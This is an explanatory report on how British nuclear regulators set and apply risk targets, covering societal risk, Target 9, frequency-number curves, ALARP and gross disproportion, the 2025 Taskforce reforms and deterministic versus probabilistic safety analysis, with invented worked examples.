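Individual risk is the chance that a particular person will die. Two accidents can therefore pose the same individual risk even if one would kill one person and the other more than 100, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) explain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. As safety consultants, they often saw companies confuse individual risk with the number of people an accident could kill, for example by making the limit on individual risk ten times stricter because ten people were exposed.

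Suppose a reactor accident with a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year spreads radioactive material over a populated region. Two million people receive an average of 1 mSv each, and the most exposed person receives 50 mSv. With a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, that person's risk of death is:

10⁻⁵ × 0.05 Sv × 0.05 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ a year

This is one fortieth of the Target 7 BSO. The accident's frequency is also one tenth of the Target 8 BSO for a dose of that size. But the expected number of deaths is 100 (2,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05).

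Societal risk therefore depends on where a plant is. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, which is guidance on chemical sites, points out that identical installations in different surroundings have the same hazard range but different consequences. A reactor on a remote coast and one upwind of a city could pose the same risk to their nearest neighbours, but an accident at the second could kill many more people.

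### How regulators chose Target 9

The BSL for Target 9 is 10⁻⁵ a year, or one in 100,000, and the BSO is 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million. Both apply to the total frequency of accidents at the site that would kill 100 or more people, including workers. ONR expects most of the deaths to be from cancers caused by very low doses to very large populations.

The target in the 1992 SAPs instead limited the frequency of releases containing specified amounts of two radioactive substances. Regulators had chosen the amounts according to how many cancer deaths they might cause. But relating releases to deaths proved difficult, as did setting equivalent amounts for sites where other substances mattered more, and research did not solve these problems.

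For the 2006 edition, regulators considered measuring such accidents by the number of deaths, the need to extend emergency planning beyond the existing zone, or both. They commissioned the Health Protection Agency, a government body, to study how these would vary between British sites. ONR explains in the 2014 SAPs that regulators chose the number of deaths because a measure based on emergency action did not have enough technical support.

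The BSL is consistent with the 1990 Barnes report on the public inquiry into an earlier proposal for Hinkley Point C. Barnes concluded that an accident killing between one hundred and several hundred people should happen no more than once in 100,000 years. ONR gives no separate derivation for the BSO, which is 100 times lower than the BSL, as in Targets 5 to 8.

### Canvey Island and the 50-death criterion

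ONR also notes that Target 9 is similar in form to a criterion in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). HSE proposed regarding the risk of an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its frequency is above one in 5,000 a year (2 × 10⁻⁴).

This criterion comes from studies of Canvey Island, an area of oil and chemical installations on the Thames. *Lees' Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a reference work on industrial safety, traces the studies to a dispute over new refineries in the early 1970s. A public inquiry into whether to revoke planning permission for one of them led to HSE's first investigation. HSE commissioned further work after responses to the investigation focused on its methods and the size of the estimated risks.

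Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after safety improvements. HSE turned that political decision into a general criterion, but warned that it might not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium.

In *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1992), HSE had given the same frequency for Canvey, about one in 5,000 a year, but for an accident causing more than 1,500 casualties. Casualties can include injured people, so the two descriptions may be compatible, but HSE did not explain the difference when it set out the 50-death criterion.

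### Frequency-number curves

HSE developed the criterion using frequency-number (F-N) curves, which show the frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people. Analysts normally plot these curves on logarithmic axes, where each step is a factor of ten.

Suppose a chemical site could have three types of accident. The first would kill 10 people and has a frequency of 10⁻³ a year, the second would kill 60 and has a frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year, and the third would kill 300 and has a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year. To plot the curve for each number N, analysts add up the frequencies of all accidents that would kill at least N people.

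A single criterion at 50 deaths does not provide a limit for other numbers. According to Stanley and colleagues, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* extended it using a line with a slope of −1. On this line, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so F × N stays constant:

F × N = (2 × 10⁻⁴) × 50 = 0.01

The limit for N or more deaths is therefore 0.01/N a year. For the invented chemical site, the comparison is:

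| Deaths (N) | Frequency of N or more deaths per year | Limit on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 60 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 300 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The site meets the 50-death criterion, because the frequency of 50 or more deaths is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ a year. But it is slightly above the line at 10 deaths, which the 50-death criterion does not test.

At 100 deaths, the line gives a limit of 0.01/100, or 10⁻⁴ a year, which is ten times the nuclear BSL. HSE's guidance put the boundary of the broadly acceptable region a factor of 100 below the line. For 100 deaths, that boundary is 10⁻⁶ a year, ten times the nuclear BSO.

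### Why the nuclear level is stricter

ONR does not compare Target 9 with this line, but in 1992 HSE gave several reasons for demanding a lower risk from nuclear power than from Canvey or from flooding in London. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the chance of a tide overtopping the barrier below one in 1,000 a year. HSE suggested that one in 1,000 a year was about the highest risk of a major disaster that society would tolerate where it had little choice.

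HSE argued that society could reasonably demand stricter standards for hazards it could choose whether to accept, such as nuclear power. This explains why the standard is stricter for reactors than for floods, but not why it is stricter than for chemical sites, because HSE intended the 50-death criterion particularly for hazards that society can choose whether to accept.

A better reason is that a country with a nuclear programme has many reactors, any of which could have the accident. If ten sites each just met the Target 9 BSL, the national frequency would be 10⁻⁴ a year, the same as the limit for one chemical site. HSE estimated that 20 to 50 modern reactors together would be about as likely to kill some hundreds of people as the Canvey installations. If it was using the figure of one in 5,000 a year for Canvey, this implies between 4 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ a year for each reactor, close to the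 BSL. However, Britain also has many chemical sites, and the 50-death criterion applies to each of them separately.

HSE also pointed out that a very large nuclear accident could make land and buildings unusable for a long time. Most chemical accidents would not do this. HSE considered the argument that people fear death from radiation more than death from other causes. This greater fear is hard to quantify, and HSE acknowledged in 2001 that there were no generally agreed weights for a dreaded cause of death such as cancer.

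The timing of the deaths supports the opposite conclusion. HSE estimated that a fatal cancer caused by radiation typically shortens life by about 15 years, compared with about 35 for an immediate accidental death. If years of life were all that mattered, 100 cancer deaths would be equivalent to about 43 immediate ones. None of the arguments produces a factor of exactly ten, so that number is a matter of judgement.

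### From a release to a number of deaths

Analysts estimate the number of deaths with a Level 3 PSA. They take the frequency and source term of each release category from Level 2, and work out how high the material rises and how long the release lasts. They then use weather records to calculate where the wind carries the material and how much settles on the ground.

People can receive a dose from the passing cloud, breathing in radioactive material, contaminated ground and food. Analysts combine the doses with a map of the population and allow for protective actions, such as evacuation and food bans, if the dutyholder can justify them. ONR warns in its guide to radiological analysis that food may be the main source of long-term exposure. The assumptions about diet in a foreign vendor's software may not suit Britain. For example, fresh milk can be an important source of exposure in Britain,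 but analysts in Japan or France may consider it insignificant.

The most widely used British dispersion model is reliable up to several tens of kilometres from the plant, but many of the deaths in a Target 9 calculation may occur much further away. Inspectors therefore have to check that the dutyholder has used a suitable model for long distances.

Analysts calculate early deaths, from very high doses, separately from late ones. For late deaths, they add up everyone's dose to get the collective dose, measured in person-sieverts, and multiply it by the risk of fatal cancer per sievert. At 5% per sievert, 100 deaths correspond to:

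100/0.05 = 2,000 person-sieverts

Many different accidents could produce this collective dose:

| Dose to each person | Number of people |
|---|---|
| 100 mSv | 20,000 |
| 10 mSv | 200,000 |
| 1 mSv | 2 million |
| 0.1 mSv | 20 million |

ONR's radiological guide uses a slightly higher risk of 5.5% per sievert, which reduces the collective dose needed to about 1,800 person-sieverts.

These are statistical deaths, and nobody could identify the victims. In 1992, HSE put the average risk of fatal cancer from all causes at about one in 300 a year. At that rate, two million people would suffer about 6,700 cancer deaths every year without any accident, so 100 more spread over several decades would be impossible to pick out.

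### Results close to 100 deaths

The same release can kill very different numbers of people depending on the weather, so analysts calculate the deaths for many weather conditions to find the probability that the release will kill at least 100 people. They multiply this probability by the frequency of the release and add up the results for all releases. If several units could release material at once, analysts also have to combine the effects.

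Earlier, the invented reactor had a release frequency of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ a year after loss of off-site power. Suppose this consists of a large early release and a smaller late one:

| Release | Frequency per year | Chance of 100 or more deaths | Contribution to Target 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and early | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 90% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Smaller and late | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 30% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ | – | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

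The result is three times the BSO but only about 3% of the BSL. A complete comparison would include every other initiating event and the rest of the site.

ONR also describes a simpler method, in which analysts count the whole frequency of a release if it has at least a 50% chance of killing 100 people, and otherwise count none of it. In this example, they would count only the early release, and the total would be 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

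Neither method works well if most of the risk comes from accidents just below the threshold. ONR illustrates this with two accidents, one that would most likely kill about 60 people and another that would most likely kill about 70. Under the 50% rule, neither counts. If analysts count only the cases with more than 100 deaths, the frequency for the 70-death accident is more than ten times that for the 60-death accident, although the consequences are only slightly worse. For accidents that would typically kill 600 and 700 people, the frequencies are almost the same. ONR tells inspectors to treat the threshold flexibly and not to ignore an accident that would kill 99 people.

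### Counting every large release

Some vendors have avoided the Level 3 calculation by assuming that every large release would kill more than 100 people. They then compare the large release frequency directly with Target 9. For the invented reactor, counting both releases in full would give 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ a year, about twice the more detailed result.

ONR accepts that this may be proportionate if the design does not yet have a site or the risks are low. Without a site, analysts do not know the local weather or population, so they would have to invent the inputs for a detailed calculation. Once a complex new power station has a site, ONR expects the full Level 3 PSA.

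The assumption is pessimistic only if the vendor's definition of a large release includes every release that could kill 100 people. A narrower definition could leave out a smaller release near a city. The assumption also makes the BSO harder to meet. A reactor that just met the typical international target of 10⁻⁶ a year for large releases would be ten times below the Target 9 BSL but ten times above the BSO.

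### Which doses to count

The number of deaths can depend heavily on very small doses. Suppose an accident exposes three groups of people:

| Group | People | Dose each | Collective dose | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the site | 10,000 | 20 mSv | 200 person-Sv | 10 |
| In the region | 1 million | 1 mSv | 1,000 person-Sv | 50 |
| Elsewhere in the country | 40 million | 0.03 mSv | 1,200 person-Sv | 60 |
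| Total | – | – | 2,400 person-Sv | 120 |

Half of the estimated deaths would be among people whose individual risk is about 1.5 in a million. If analysts ignored doses below 0.1 mSv, the estimate would fall to 60 and the accident would probably no longer count towards Target 9.

The calculation assumes that risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. ONR notes that the risk factors come mainly from populations exposed at very high dose rates, so it is uncertain how well they apply to low exposures. It also advises against calculating cancer deaths from trivial individual doses, although it expects most of the deaths in Target 9 to come from very low doses. The SAPs do not set a boundary between trivial and very low doses, and ONR's radiological guide refers inspectors to other bodies' advice on cut-offs, describing that advice as evolving.

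ONR interprets Target 9 as a test of how well a design limits the likelihood of large releases, so counting deaths consistently arguably matters more than predicting them accurately. Consistency still requires an agreed cut-off, because otherwise two dutyholders could get different results from the same release.

Analysts also count only deaths that occur in the UK and within 100 years. These limits followed from the Health Protection Agency's studies, and ONR treats them as part of the target, so changing them would mean reconsidering the BSL and BSO too. The 2026 draft keeps the same two frequencies for what it calls Risk Indicator 9, but its guidance on the indicator does not mention the 100-year or UK limits.

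### One threshold for all large accidents

Target 9 does not distinguish between an accident that kills 100 people and one that kills 10,000. Suppose each of three reactors could have only one type of large accident:

| Reactor | Frequency per year | Deaths | Average deaths per year | Compared with the BSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁷ | 100 | 10⁻⁵ | Equal |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁻³ | Equal |
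| C | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Twice as high |

Reactor C does worst against the target, but reactor B would kill 50 times as many people on average as reactor C. If the target followed a line with a slope of −1 through the basic safety objective (BSO), an accident as severe as reactor B's would have to be no more frequent than 10⁻⁹ a year.

In 1992 HSE defended using a single reference accident that could kill between 100 and 1,000 people. The number of deaths within that range depended on arbitrary factors such as the weather, and the calculated chances of killing 100 and 1,000 people were not very different. A much larger accident was substantially less likely. If this is true of a particular plant, limiting the frequency of accidents that kill 100 people also limits the frequency of much worse ones.

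Whether this is true depends on the plant and its surroundings, so analysts need to check. ONR tells inspectors that 1,000 deaths are less acceptable than 100 at the same frequency, and suggests they also look at the peak and total numbers of deaths. A dutyholder with a Level 3 PSA already has the information for a full F-N curve, so it could show the larger accidents with little extra effort.

### Evacuation and contaminated land

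Target 9 counts only deaths from radiation. Evacuation can prevent some of these deaths, but it can also kill people, such as hospital patients who do not survive the move. Suppose a release would cause 130 radiation deaths without evacuation and 70 with it, but the evacuation itself would kill 40 people. The total would be 110 deaths, but only the 70 from radiation would count, so the accident would be below the threshold of 100.

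Contaminated land raises a similar problem. Authorities could prevent most of the cancers by moving everyone out of a large area and banning food produced there, but people might lose their homes and farms for decades. A release over a thinly populated area could also do great damage without causing 100 deaths.

ONR recognises that the target does not directly cover environmental damage or the cost of cleaning up. It uses the number of deaths as a surrogate for these effects, and expects the dutyholder's ALARP case to include all the effects on society directly attributable to the accident. The surrogate is reasonable where larger releases cause both more deaths and more contamination, but it is much weaker where protective actions prevent the deaths without preventing the contamination.

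In 1992 HSE suggested a more complete measure, a table listing every type of harm with its probability. It called the total "detriment", but nobody had an agreed way to add up deaths, lost land and other harm. The 2026 draft of the SAPs addresses land more directly by calling for designers to practically eliminate large releases. This means making them physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. The draft defines a large release as one that would require protective actions without a limit in time or area. A release that made a wide area uninhabitable would meet this definition even if everyone left in time and nobody died from radiation.

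## Tolerable risk, ALARP and gross disproportion

The operator of a nuclear site can keep risks below all of ONR's risk levels and still break the law. Most of the levels are ONR policy, while the duty to reduce risk comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The Act requires employers to protect their workers and everyone else their work affects "so far as is reasonably practicable", and it does not set a level of risk at which this duty ends.

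### The legal test

The accepted meaning of the phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The court described a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, on the other. An employer may refuse a precaution only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. If the two roughly balance, the employer has to take the precaution.

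ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the October 2025 guide for inspectors, summarises the test as two questions: what more could the dutyholder do to reduce the risk, and why should it not do so?

The sacrifice can include profit lost while a reactor is shut down, as well as the cost of equipment, installation and training. If the reactor was going to shut down anyway, only the extra days count. ONR ignores whether a dutyholder can afford the measure, because it holds all dutyholders to the same standard. A dutyholder cannot count costs that fall on another company at a neighbouring site.

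Most of these judgements are qualitative. The courts have the final say in any particular case, but they have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a disproportion gross.

### The three regions of risk

Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into Sizewell B, recommended in his 1987 report that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear power stations. HSE's 1992 guidelines, which it extended to all industries in 2001, led to a framework with three regions:

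| Region | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Society would not live with the risk except in unusual circumstances |
| Tolerable | People will live with the risk for the sake of the benefits if someone is controlling it properly |
| Broadly acceptable | The risk is comparable to ordinary ones, such as crossing the road |

The BSLs and BSOs mark the boundaries between the regions. They help ONR decide where to focus, but the legal duty applies in all three regions. A risk can therefore be ALARP and still unacceptable, for example at an old waste store, which cannot simply be shut down.

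The opposite case, in which a risk is below the BSO but not yet ALARP, matters more for PSA. Suppose that loss of off-site power is the only cause of accidents in the invented reactor, and that one in ten fuel damage accidents gives someone off the site a dose of more than 1,000 mSv. The frequency of such doses is then 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ a year, below the BSO of 10⁻⁶. If the operators could halve that frequency by spending £50,000 on a better test procedure, they would almost certainly have to do so. The PSA result does not show whether anyone has looked for such an option.

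### Good practice before calculation

ONR expects a dutyholder to start with relevant good practice, the measures that normally reduce a risk to ALARP in similar circumstances. These can be physical, such as the number of safety systems, or organisational, such as a maintenance schedule. "Good" means good enough to satisfy the law. Best practice may go further, and ONR should not normally ask for it.

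ONR ranks sources of relevant good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. Approved codes of practice, which have a special legal status, come first, followed by regulators' published guidance, other written standards, and then unwritten but well-established industry practice. Relevant good practice is a policy concept with no legal status, so a dutyholder may choose another approach if it reduces the risk to ALARP.

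One reason to start here is that the people who write standards have usually weighed risk against cost already. Another is that a calculation can make almost any safeguard look poor value if the estimated accident frequency is low enough. Suppose good practice calls for a fire wall between the invented reactor's two diesels. The wall would cost £1 million, and its benefit, calculated from the PSA, is £100,000. ONR would not let the dutyholder leave out the wall on this basis. The dutyholder would have to show that some other protection was at least as good.

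For an existing plant, the dutyholder compares its safety measures with modern standards and closes any gap unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate. If the full improvement cannot be justified, the dutyholder should consider part of it. If a new plant copies a recent one, ONR may accept the earlier plant as a template without reopening old ALARP arguments, provided that the overall risk is low. Operating experience or differences between the sites may still require changes.

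Good practice is less helpful for novel designs, which have few precedents. For these designs, it is only the starting point for a more detailed argument, which may include numbers.

### What PSA adds to a cost-benefit test

Cost-benefit analysis expresses the risk and the sacrifice in the same unit, usually pounds. PSA estimates how much a measure would reduce the frequency of accidents, which is the hardest input to get any other way.

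Suppose a measure would halve the invented reactor's fuel damage frequency of 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ a year, and the reactor will run for 60 years. The expected number of accidents averted is:

3.4 × 10⁻⁶ × 60 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴

If an accident would cost an average of £10 billion, an invented figure that includes deaths, clean-up and economic damage off the site, the measure is worth about £2 million. Analysts then multiply this by a disproportion factor to find how much the dutyholder should be prepared to spend:

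| Disproportion factor | Spending limit |
|---|---|
| 1 (benefit equals cost) | £2 million |
| 2 | £4 million |
| 10 | £20 million |

A measure costing £3 million would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. With a factor of 2, the dutyholder would have to adopt it.

The £10 billion is an average over accidents of different severity, which a Level 2 PSA can separate. Suppose an accident costs £1 billion if the containment holds and £91 billion if it fails, and that it fails in one accident in ten. Halving the probability of containment failure would avert 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ releases a year, each costing an extra £90 billion. Over 60 years, this is worth about £1.8 million, almost as much as halving the frequency of fuel damage, but a Level 1 model would give it no value.

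The share of diesel failures that stop both machines could plausibly be from 1% to 10%, so the value of halving the fuel damage frequency ranges from £0.9 million to £3.5 million. With a gross disproportion factor of 2, a £5 million measure would be unnecessary at the lower end of that range and compulsory at the upper end. Discounting at 1.5% a year reduces the central figure of £2 million to about £1.3 million.

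ONR expects sensitivity studies with any cost-benefit analysis and does not accept the analysis as the whole argument. A dutyholder cannot use such an analysis to justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering.

### Why the factor rises with the risk

ONR has no formula for deciding when a disproportion is gross. Its guidance refers to evidence that John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, gave to the Sizewell B inquiry. Locke suggested a disproportion factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for higher ones. ONR starts from the factor of 10 for high risks and then judges each case separately. Where a risk is above a BSL, it expects a very high disproportion before a dutyholder can refuse an improvement.

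Without a rising factor, the calculation would ignore how much risk people already face. Suppose the same measure would avert 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ accidents a year at each of two reactors, one near the BSO and the other near the BSL. The measure is worth £2 million at both. But people near the second reactor face a much larger risk, and if the PSA has underestimated it, the true risk may already be unacceptable. With Locke's factors, the first operator would have to spend up to £4 million and the second up to £20 million.

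### Benefits the model cannot show

Analysts can also calculate zero benefit for a useful measure. Suppose the invented reactor's backup fails with probability 0.1 because of its Class 3 control system, and the analysts chose that figure because ONR initially accepts it for the class. If a better controller in the same class halved the actual failure probability, the analysts would still enter 0.1. The calculated benefit would be zero, so spending even £1,000 would look grossly disproportionate, although the real benefit would be the £2 million worked out above.

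The limit of 0.1 applies because the evidence for the system's reliability is weak. It does not show whether a better controller would work, so it does not justify refusing one. The dutyholder can instead argue from engineering judgement or rerun the model without the limit.

Pessimistic assumptions can have the same effect, and ONR gives severe accidents as an example. If analysts assume that the containment always fails once the fuel has melted, the model shows no benefit from a measure that would sometimes prevent that failure.

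### Short periods of high risk

Averaging risk over a year can make a dangerous week seem acceptable. With one diesel and the backup out of service, the invented reactor has a 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ probability of fuel damage in one week. At £10 billion per accident, avoiding that risk is worth £190,000, or £1.9 million with a gross disproportion factor of 10. If shutting down for the week would cost £5 million in lost sales, the calculation favours keeping the reactor running.

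ONR does not generally accept this kind of "time at risk" argument if it relies only on the period being short. Almost any condition looks harmless if the period is brief enough, and a plant may have many such periods. The calculation above also leaves out the option of repairing the two machines in separate weeks, which would be much safer and might cost very little.

The remaining life of a plant raises a similar problem. Halving the invented reactor's fuel damage frequency is worth £340,000 over ten years, so with a factor of 2 the operator could refuse a measure costing £1 million. If the operator then extended the reactor's life ten years at a time, it could refuse the measure at every extension and still run the reactor for 60 years, for which it should have been prepared to spend £4 million. ONR may accept an argument based on remaining life if the closing date is irrevocably fixed,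 typically no more than ten years ahead, but normally not if the risk is above a BSL.

A temporary increase in risk can sometimes reduce the total risk. Suppose a decaying waste store has an accident frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year and would stay in use for another 50 years. Emptying it would raise the frequency to 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year for four years and then remove the hazard. The expected number of accidents is 0.005 if the waste stays and 0.002 if it is removed. ONR considers the risk over the whole period in such cases, although it still expects the dutyholder to control the hazard throughout. It may also prefer a simple safety measure that is ready soon to a better one that would delay the work for years, because the store continues to deteriorate.

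### The Taskforce's case against current practice

Some critics think this system is now far too demanding. In 2025 the Prime Minister set up the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, to find ways of building nuclear projects faster and more cheaply without compromising safety. In its final report that November, the Taskforce concluded that ALARP sometimes requires ever lower risks for negligible benefit.

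It blamed both dutyholders and inspectors. Features of the newest plants become good practice for the next ones, and dutyholders treat ONR's guidance as a list of requirements. They often add another safety measure because they expect that to take less effort than arguing with an inspector. Inspectors may say that a proposal is not good enough without saying what would be.

Two of the Taskforce's examples come from the GDA of the UK ABWR. Some ONR inspectors challenged the position of the spent fuel pool. They cited a 30-centimetre lifting limit at Sizewell B, a very different design, as good practice. One suggested alternative needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR accepted the original design after considerable cost and delay.

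In the second example, the designers added expensive air filters that reduced the dose from emissions by only one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If that limit is the public one of 1 mSv a year, the filters cut a person's risk of fatal cancer by about one in 200 million a year.

These examples are striking but hard to check, because the Taskforce did not reference the evidence behind its case studies, partly so that people would speak openly. The first is about applying another plant's practice too rigidly, the second is about very small doses in normal operation, and neither depends on a disproportion factor. The Taskforce's main numerical complaint also concerned normal operation, where the BSO for the public was 0.02 mSv a year, less than a hundredth of the average person's annual dose from all sources. The Taskforce accepted that not all of ONR's targets have this problem and that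 some reflect the potential for a very large accident.

The Taskforce also objected that the dutyholder's ALARP case leaves out the harm to health and the climate when a safety measure delays a reactor. By the Taskforce's figures, one reactor at Hinkley Point C could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. The Taskforce thought the government should consider the harm from such delays when it decides what risk is tolerable.

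It wanted dutyholders to use cost-benefit analysis more often. It found that they commonly use PSA to estimate the benefit of a measure, but seldom compare this with the cost in a formal analysis.

### Should the disproportion have to be gross?

The Taskforce found the case law inconsistent. In a 2011 Supreme Court case, *Baker v Quantum*, Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the law. Lawyers disagree about whether this remark is binding. The Taskforce recommended new regulations that would replace the gross disproportion test with a proportionality test. Decision-makers would consider the hazard, its likelihood, the possible harm, and the cost and difficulty of the measure, along with official guidance and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity.

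The Taskforce also wanted the government to direct ONR to treat risks at or below broadly acceptable levels as ALARP unless there were strong and compelling reasons not to. For the invented reactor, this could remove the pressure to make the £50,000 improvement, although the fact that the improvement is cheap and effective might count as a compelling reason.

The Taskforce understood current practice to be a factor of 10 at the BSL and 1 at the BSO. If that is right, its proposal would change little for low risks. But Locke's factor for low risks was 2, and moving from 2 to 1 would reduce the spending limit in the worked example from £4 million to £2 million. Uncertainty about shared diesel failures makes a larger difference than this. The proposal would matter most for high risks, where the limit could fall from £20 million to £2 million if "proportionate" came to mean a factor of 1. The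 Taskforce did not propose a number, but said that decisions should take account of the level of risk.

The effects could extend well beyond nuclear sites because the 1974 Act covers all employers. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025), a commentary for the law firm Burges Salmon, points to important consequences for health and safety regulation in other industries.

### The response from government, ONR and critics

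The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, accepted the case for reform but was more cautious than the Taskforce about changing the legal test. It promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, whereas the Taskforce had wanted to drop "gross". The government planned to consult by summer 2026 and finish any changes by the end of the year. Its expert panel on tolerable risk would not reconsider the legal dose limits or the framework itself.

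Another proposed law would let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth. At present, ONR first judges whether a risk is ALARP, and then decides what to do about any shortfall. At the second step, it can consider factors such as the effect on other sites, and it may grant permission if the shortfall is small. But ONR regards the need for decarbonisation and "keeping the lights on" as outside its authority. The new law would change what counts as reasonably practicable if it applied to the first step, but dutyholders would have the same duty as before if it applied only to the second.

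ONR publicly welcomed the Taskforce's findings (ONR, 2025) and the government's decision to accept all the Taskforce's recommendations (ONR, 2026). It had already helped to write nine principles for applying ALARP, which the government issued in February 2026. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK reforms nuclear regulation*, these call for flexibility in how a dutyholder demonstrates that a risk is ALARP, since several methods may be valid. An ONR manager quoted in ONR's *Government regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026) described the principles as "re-established", which suggests that ONR saw them as a return to the original approach.

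Critics question whether the government has shown that regulation is the problem. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in their policy brief *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the push for deregulation rests on assumptions rather than evidence and downplays safety risks. They also suspect that the government wants a larger civil nuclear industry partly to sustain the one that builds nuclear submarines. The campaign group Stop Sizewell C's *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) cites concerns among EDF insiders about the EPR, and if that design is hard to build, regulation explains less of the delay.

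ONR's independence is also at issue. The Taskforce reported concern about ONR answering to a department that promotes nuclear power, but made no recommendation because it saw no clear solution. The government nevertheless moved sponsorship of ONR from the Department for Work and Pensions to DESNZ on 1 August 2026 (ONR, 2026). DESNZ is responsible for energy policy, including new nuclear power stations. The move does not change how inspectors apply the ALARP test, but it may make critics less willing to trust a looser test.

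By autumn 2026, ONR's guidance had changed more than the law. ONR issued a policy confirming that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept not prescribed by law, and said this would not lower safety standards. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations (Wangmo, 2026, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*). The promised clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late. In November the government still aimed to complete the reforms by the end of 2027 (Bradstock, 2026, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*).

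## Weighing probabilistic results against deterministic analysis

A PSA estimates how often safety systems will fail, but it assumes that a working system is powerful enough to do its job. Engineers establish this with deterministic analysis, in which they assume that a fault or accident has happened and calculate whether the plant can withstand it. ONR expects the safety case for a power reactor to include both analyses, which sometimes support different conclusions.

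### What design basis analysis demands

Whether a fault belongs in the design basis analysis (DBA) depends on how often it would happen and how large a dose it would cause if no safety system responded. ONR's *Design Basis Analysis* (2022) sets a higher frequency cut-off for natural hazards (10⁻⁴ a year) than for plant faults (about 10⁻⁵ a year) because records are too short to support estimates for rarer events. To compensate, analysts estimate the severity of the 10,000-year event pessimistically.

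The dose threshold rises as faults become rarer. In its 2026 draft of the SAPs, ONR gives these levels:

| Frequency of the fault per year | Dose on the site | Dose off the site |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10⁻³ | 20 mSv | 1 mSv |
| 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ | 200 mSv | 10 mSv |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ | 500 mSv | 100 mSv |

If the dose would exceed the level without protection, ONR expects design basis analysis. Inspectors then compare the same levels with the dose expected when the safety systems work, although the aim is to have no release and at least one barrier intact.

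Analysts deliberately make the test hard. Besides the single failure and the worst permitted starting conditions described earlier, they assume that equipment is out for maintenance wherever the rules allow it. They sometimes combine a temperature and a pressure that could never occur together. They commonly assume that operators take no action in the control room for the first 30 minutes, or elsewhere on the plant for the first 60 minutes.

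Faults that occur more than once in 1,000 years normally need a second, different means of protection. This looks like a purely deterministic rule, but ONR explains it with probabilities. It accepts no claim better than 10⁻⁵ for the chance that a common cause disables a whole safety system, and DBA for high-hazard facilities typically covers sequences down to about 10⁻⁷ a year. In the invented reactor, loss of off-site power has a frequency of 0.05 a year. Even if its diesels were as reliable as ONR would ever accept, the frequency of losing all of them would be:

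0.05 × 10⁻⁵ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year

This is above the cut-off, so the dutyholder has to show that the backup can cope without the diesels.

A dutyholder could try to avoid the rule by dividing loss of off-site power into 60 separate causes, each rarer than 10⁻³ a year. ONR therefore expects dutyholders to add together the frequencies of faults that need the same safety measures. It accepts separate treatment when the plant responds differently. For example, a large pipe break in a pressurised water reactor quickly lowers the pressure enough for low-pressure pumps to inject water, but after a small break something else may have to reduce the pressure first.

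### Where severe accident analysis takes over

Severe accident analysis covers accidents in which these protections have failed or events were worse than the designers allowed for. ONR's *Severe Accident Analysis* (2022) defines a severe accident as one that could give someone off-site a dose of more than 100 mSv, or that moves a substantial quantity of radioactive material within the plant and threatens the remaining barriers.

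Analysts focus more on how to stop the accident getting worse than on how it began. If the fuel has melted, for instance, they calculate how much hydrogen will collect in the containment, whether it could explode, and how quickly the molten fuel will erode the concrete floor. They then look for measures that would still help, such as filtered vents or mobile pumps.

Severe accident calculations normally use best estimates, and analysts do not have to assume an additional single failure. Staff deciding when to open a vent need to know when the pressure will probably reach its limit, and a very pessimistic calculation could lead them to release radioactive material too soon. ONR does not let dutyholders dismiss a severe accident merely because it is rare. It also expects the equipment for these accidents to be as independent as possible of the equipment that has already failed.

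Under the 2026 draft, analysts can move gradually from pessimistic to realistic assumptions as the frequency of a sequence falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ a year. It should then matter less whether a fault is just inside or just outside the design basis.

### What each method can show

| Method | What it shows best | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Design basis analysis | Whether each safety system has enough capacity, and what operating limits the plant needs | The total risk, and which faults matter most |
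| PSA | The total risk, the main contributors and the links between systems | How much spare capacity a system has |
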